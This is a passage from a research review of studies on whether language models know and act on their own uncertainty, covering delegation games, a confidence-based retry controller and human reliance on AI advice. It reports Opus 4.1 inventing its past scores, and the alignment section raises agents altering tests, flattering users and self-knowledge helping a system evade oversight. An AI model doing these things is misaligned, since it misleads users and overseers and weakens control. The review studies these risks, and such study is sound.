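In these calculations each reporter acts on its numbers, but a real model may state a sensible confidence and then fail to act on it. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* therefore tests how models use their self-knowledge instead of asking them to describe it. Ackerman adapted the idea from animal research, where a typical experiment lets the animal skip a trial when it is unsure.

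In the Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, aiming to maximize the pair's correct answers. The prompt first shows the teammate's results on 50 earlier questions. The game used 447 science questions from the GPQA benchmark and 500 factual questions from SimpleQA, with a multiple-choice and a short-answer version of each set. It tested seventeen models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, which ran without extended reasoning.

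Each model had already answered the same questions in an ordinary test. A model that uses its self-knowledge should answer the questions it got right on that test and delegate the others. Ackerman measured this with a partial correlation, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. Many models scored above zero, and newer ones mostly scored higher, but no model exceeded 0.3 on any of the four question sets, and few did well on all of them.

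For some models, Ackerman could also compare the decision with how evenly the model had spread its probability over the options in the earlier test. This correlation reached nearly 0.5. It is higher partly because it measures only whether a model acts on its own uncertainty, so a model that is sure of an outdated dose and keeps the question would count as a success.

The models often relied on the visible features of a question instead. Nearly 30% of the features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For instance, several models delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. OpenAI's models were nearly always too reluctant to delegate, and some models were reluctant even when the teammate had a perfect record. The signal itself may also change with the prompt, since models gave a different answer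 from the earlier test on almost 30% of the questions they chose to answer.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than its stronger member alone, by 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most other cases, the team would have done better if the stronger member had answered everything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also the model that learned to accept fewer tasks in Barkan and colleagues' experiment.

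A model might favour answering just because a likely answer competes with the token for "delegate". When models first chose only whether to answer, the effect shrank but generally survived. Another explanation, that some questions are hard for models in general, is harder to exclude. Ackerman controlled for how hard a model thought a question would be for college-educated people, but not for how hard it was for other models. Moran and Whiting's results suggest that this shared difficulty could account for some of the remaining correlation.

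Still, the models' decisions in the game mostly tracked their earlier uncertainty better than their stated confidence did, and depended less on surface cues. This supports testing self-knowledge by observing what models do. The explanations some models volunteered were much less trustworthy. Opus 4.1 sometimes made up its score on the earlier questions, giving it as 22% before one decision to delegate and 64% before a decision to answer.

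### Avoiding an answer without seeing it

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answers. The model is given a question from the earlier test, is told (truthfully or not) that its answer was wrong, and has to give a different one. The prompt does not show the old answer, so the model must work out what it would naturally answer and avoid it.

Models also change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman ran a control in which the prompt claimed that the first response had been lost in transmission. If $r_0$ is the rate of change in the control and $r$ the rate in the game, the score is

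$$\text{lift}=\frac{r-r_0}{1-r_0}.$$

A model that changes 20% of its answers in the control and 60% in the game would score 0.5. The best models changed their answers about half as often as they should have.

Three simpler strategies could also raise the score: picking at random, picking an implausible option, and adding noise to the choice. Random picking would leave accuracy at chance on questions the model had originally got wrong, but the models whose scores rose did better than chance. A model that avoids its own first choice should move to its second choice, unlike one that picks implausible options. Noise should spread the model's probability over more options. Among the models whose token probabilities were available, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed all of these checks on both multiple-choice sets.

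Even the models' successes don't look much like a person rehearsing an answer and then rejecting it, because the models were more likely to switch when they had been unsure at first. A firm first answer should be the easiest to anticipate and avoid.

The dosing assistant would need this ability if a pharmacist told it to stop giving the dose it remembers, without naming that dose. But avoiding the old dose would not give it the new one, and its second choice could be an even older dose.

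### A controller outside the model

If a model has useful self-knowledge but uses it poorly, software could act on it instead. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for a score between 0 and 1 before they began each problem and again after they answered. Both scores tended to be higher on problems the models got right, but the models did not consistently reason for longer when their scores were low.

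The researchers then built a controller around Claude Sonnet 4.6. The controller works in four steps:

1. The model gives its first score without doing any work on the problem, then solves it and scores its answer.
2. A small classifier reads both scores and decides whether to trust the answer. It has learned from 100 graded problems how this model's scores relate to its success.
3. If the classifier does not trust the answer, the model tries again, up to four attempts in all. It sees its earlier answers and its stated reasons for doubt, but not the earlier reasoning, which might draw it back into the same mistake.
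4. If there are several attempts, a separate call to a model reads them and picks one. It does not see the scores.

On 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9% with no change to the model.

| Method | Accuracy | Attempts per problem | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Model criticises and revises its own answer | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
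| Four attempts on every problem, one chosen | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Controller | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

Accuracy rose most on hard programming problems, from 55.0% to 74.6%, and fell slightly on easy ones, from 95.4% to 94.7%.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from self-knowledge. In a separate test on 100 problems, the full system got 47.0% right, while a version that retried at random, with the same number of attempts, got 45.7%. With so few problems, the full system's true accuracy could be anywhere from 37% to 57%, so this test can't show which version is more accurate. However, the scores clearly helped the controller decide which answers to trust. The answers it accepted after one attempt were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% for the random version, which is about the accuracy of a single attempt.

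The model's confidence scores did not help it choose between attempts at the same problem. Confidence varied more than five times as much between problems as between attempts at one problem, and picking the attempt with the highest score was no more accurate than making a single attempt. The model's confidence seems to reflect the problem more than the answer, as Moran and Whiting's results would suggest.

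The controller also could not correct confident errors. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% when the first answer had a low confidence score and from 36% to 55% when the score was middling, but it fell from 67% to 64% when the score was high. About a third of the most confident answers were wrong, and the system usually accepted them without another try. A superseded dose would be among these errors.

The same controller also won't work with every model. Of the nine models, only Sonnet 4.6 met all the standards Cao and colleagues set for discrimination and calibration. Gemini 3 Flash separated right answers from wrong ones well, but its scores were about 50 points away from its real accuracy. Learning from graded problems closed most of that gap. Gemma 4's first score was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.53, so it gives a controller little useful information.

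### Dividing effort and using tools

Sending the most effort to the least confident answers is not always sensible. Suppose each attempt at a problem is independent, with a probability $p$ of success, and something such as a set of software tests can recognise a right answer. The $n$th attempt then adds

$$p(1-p)^{n-1}$$

to the chance of solving it. A second attempt adds 25 points if $p$ is 50%, but fewer than 5 points if $p$ is 5% or 95%. A rule that divides effort in inverse proportion to confidence, like the one in Oh and Gobet's design, would spend most of it on problems the system will probably never solve. The formula does not apply to the superseded dose, where the attempts are not independent.

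An agent needs to estimate whether it is right so far and how much another attempt would help. In their survey, Liu and colleagues report that language models have limited ability to do this, or to decide when to keep searching and when to move on. They describe research on the subject as sparse.

It also cites Li and others, who trained a probe on a model's internal signals of its own competence and used it to decide when to call a tool. This improved decisions about tool use, but the survey points out that the judgement came from an external component, not from the model itself. For a hospital this distinction hardly matters, since the harness can read a probe or a stored list of known failures and fetch the guideline whether or not the model requests it. But a signal of competence is little help in choosing which tool to use, because that depends on the cause of the doubt.

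### When a person makes the final decision

On a ward, an AI assistant's self-assessment usually has to change what a nurse or doctor does. *Beyond "ChatGPT Can Make Mistakes"* (Welsch, 2026) tested several ways of helping people judge an AI assistant and themselves. The 917 participants worked on 12 planning and organising problems. Some used an ordinary assistant, while others also got a card showing how reliable it was on each task, contrasting replies to compare, pauses in the work, or a prompt to reflect after each problem.

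The reliability cards and the contrasting replies reduced overconfidence and made people's estimates more accurate. Across all the problems together, confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, but the experiment did not establish the same improvement within individual problems. A card about a type of task can show people which problems are risky, but not whether a particular answer is wrong. The experiment also did not establish that performance improved, though this does not show that the cards had no effect on it.

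Making people doubt their own judgment may do little good unless they can act on that doubt, for example by delegating the decision. In the experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts made predictions and could delegate each one to an AI. Explanations of how the AI made its predictions improved the experts' understanding of their own ability, so they delegated more often and more effectively. This happened mainly when an explanation showed that the AI reasoned differently from them, which reduced their overconfidence.

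More specific information about an AI's record may also help. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026), a study with 272 participants, reports that stating an AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but showing its performance on similar past cases did. The benefit was greatest when the AI was confident but wrong. Reporter A's 70% label is an overall accuracy figure, while Reporter B provides something closer to performance on similar cases. Participants did not report understanding the system any better, so asking users whether a warning is clear would be a poor test of whether it works.

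In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), people received descriptions of how an AI behaved on particular groups of cases. In a bird classification task, people who had the AI and the descriptions were more accurate than either people working alone or the AI alone. On another task, the descriptions helped, but people using them with the AI were still less accurate than the AI alone.

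A less accurate assistant could be more useful. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) develops a model that predicts this and sets up a test in which people judge which colour of dots is most common. One assistant is right 55% of the time, but its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). The others are right 66% of the time. If a person can also get 55% right alone, and takes over only when the first assistant is unsure, the pair could be right about 80% of the time. This assumes that people use the assistant's confidence almost perfectly and that the cases it gets wrong are no harder for them than the rest.

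People may use the option to decline much less well when they have AI advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who could always decline to answer. Those with access to AI advice almost never declined, even when the advice appeared on the screen unrequested. They were right about a third as often as participants without AI, yet almost twice as confident. The researchers had chosen questions that the AI got wrong, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show how ordinary advice affects accuracy. Payments for accuracy and penalties for mistakes led people with AI advice to decline more often, but still much less often than those without it.

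A nurse who sees "10 mg, 50% confident" may remember only the 10 mg, which is a reason for a dosing assistant to withhold a doubtful dose until someone has checked it.

### Consequences for alignment

Some alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, argue that better metacognition would make this easier. One reason is that developers hope to use AI systems for alignment research, where a model that makes convincing but mistaken arguments could mislead them about whether a safety method works. This danger grows if models get better at arguing without getting better at noticing their own mistakes. On this view, a model would be a safer research assistant if it checked its conclusions or reported when the evidence did not settle a question.

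A system may act well in most situations but badly in a few, and self-assessment might also help it recognise those cases. A coding agent about to alter the tests instead of fixing the program might catch this if it first compared the plan with its instructions. An agent with long-term memory might notice that a goal it was about to store conflicted with its other aims.

This would work only if the system's aims were mostly good to begin with, a limit its proponents accept. Checking for consistency makes a system more faithful to whatever aims it has, so a misaligned system would become more consistently misaligned. Better self-assessment also would not remove the incentive to flatter users if training rewards their approval, since a model could correctly assess a user's plan as bad and still praise it.

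Accurate self-assessment also makes any system more capable, whether its aims are good or harmful, because the system knows which tasks it is likely to fail and when to get help. Like Ji-An and colleagues, Liu and colleagues worry that this ability could help a system evade oversight. Ackerman adds that a system with information about itself that others lack may be harder to predict and control.

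How these effects balance is uncertain. The experiments on delegation and retries measure whether self-knowledge improves answers, but not whether it makes a system's aims more stable or its misbehaviour harder to detect. In the threshold formula, better self-knowledge improves only the estimate of $p$. The values of $b$ and $c$ depend on the system's aims. A system that assigned no penalty to misleading people would have a threshold of zero and would answer every question, even when it knew its answer was wrong.
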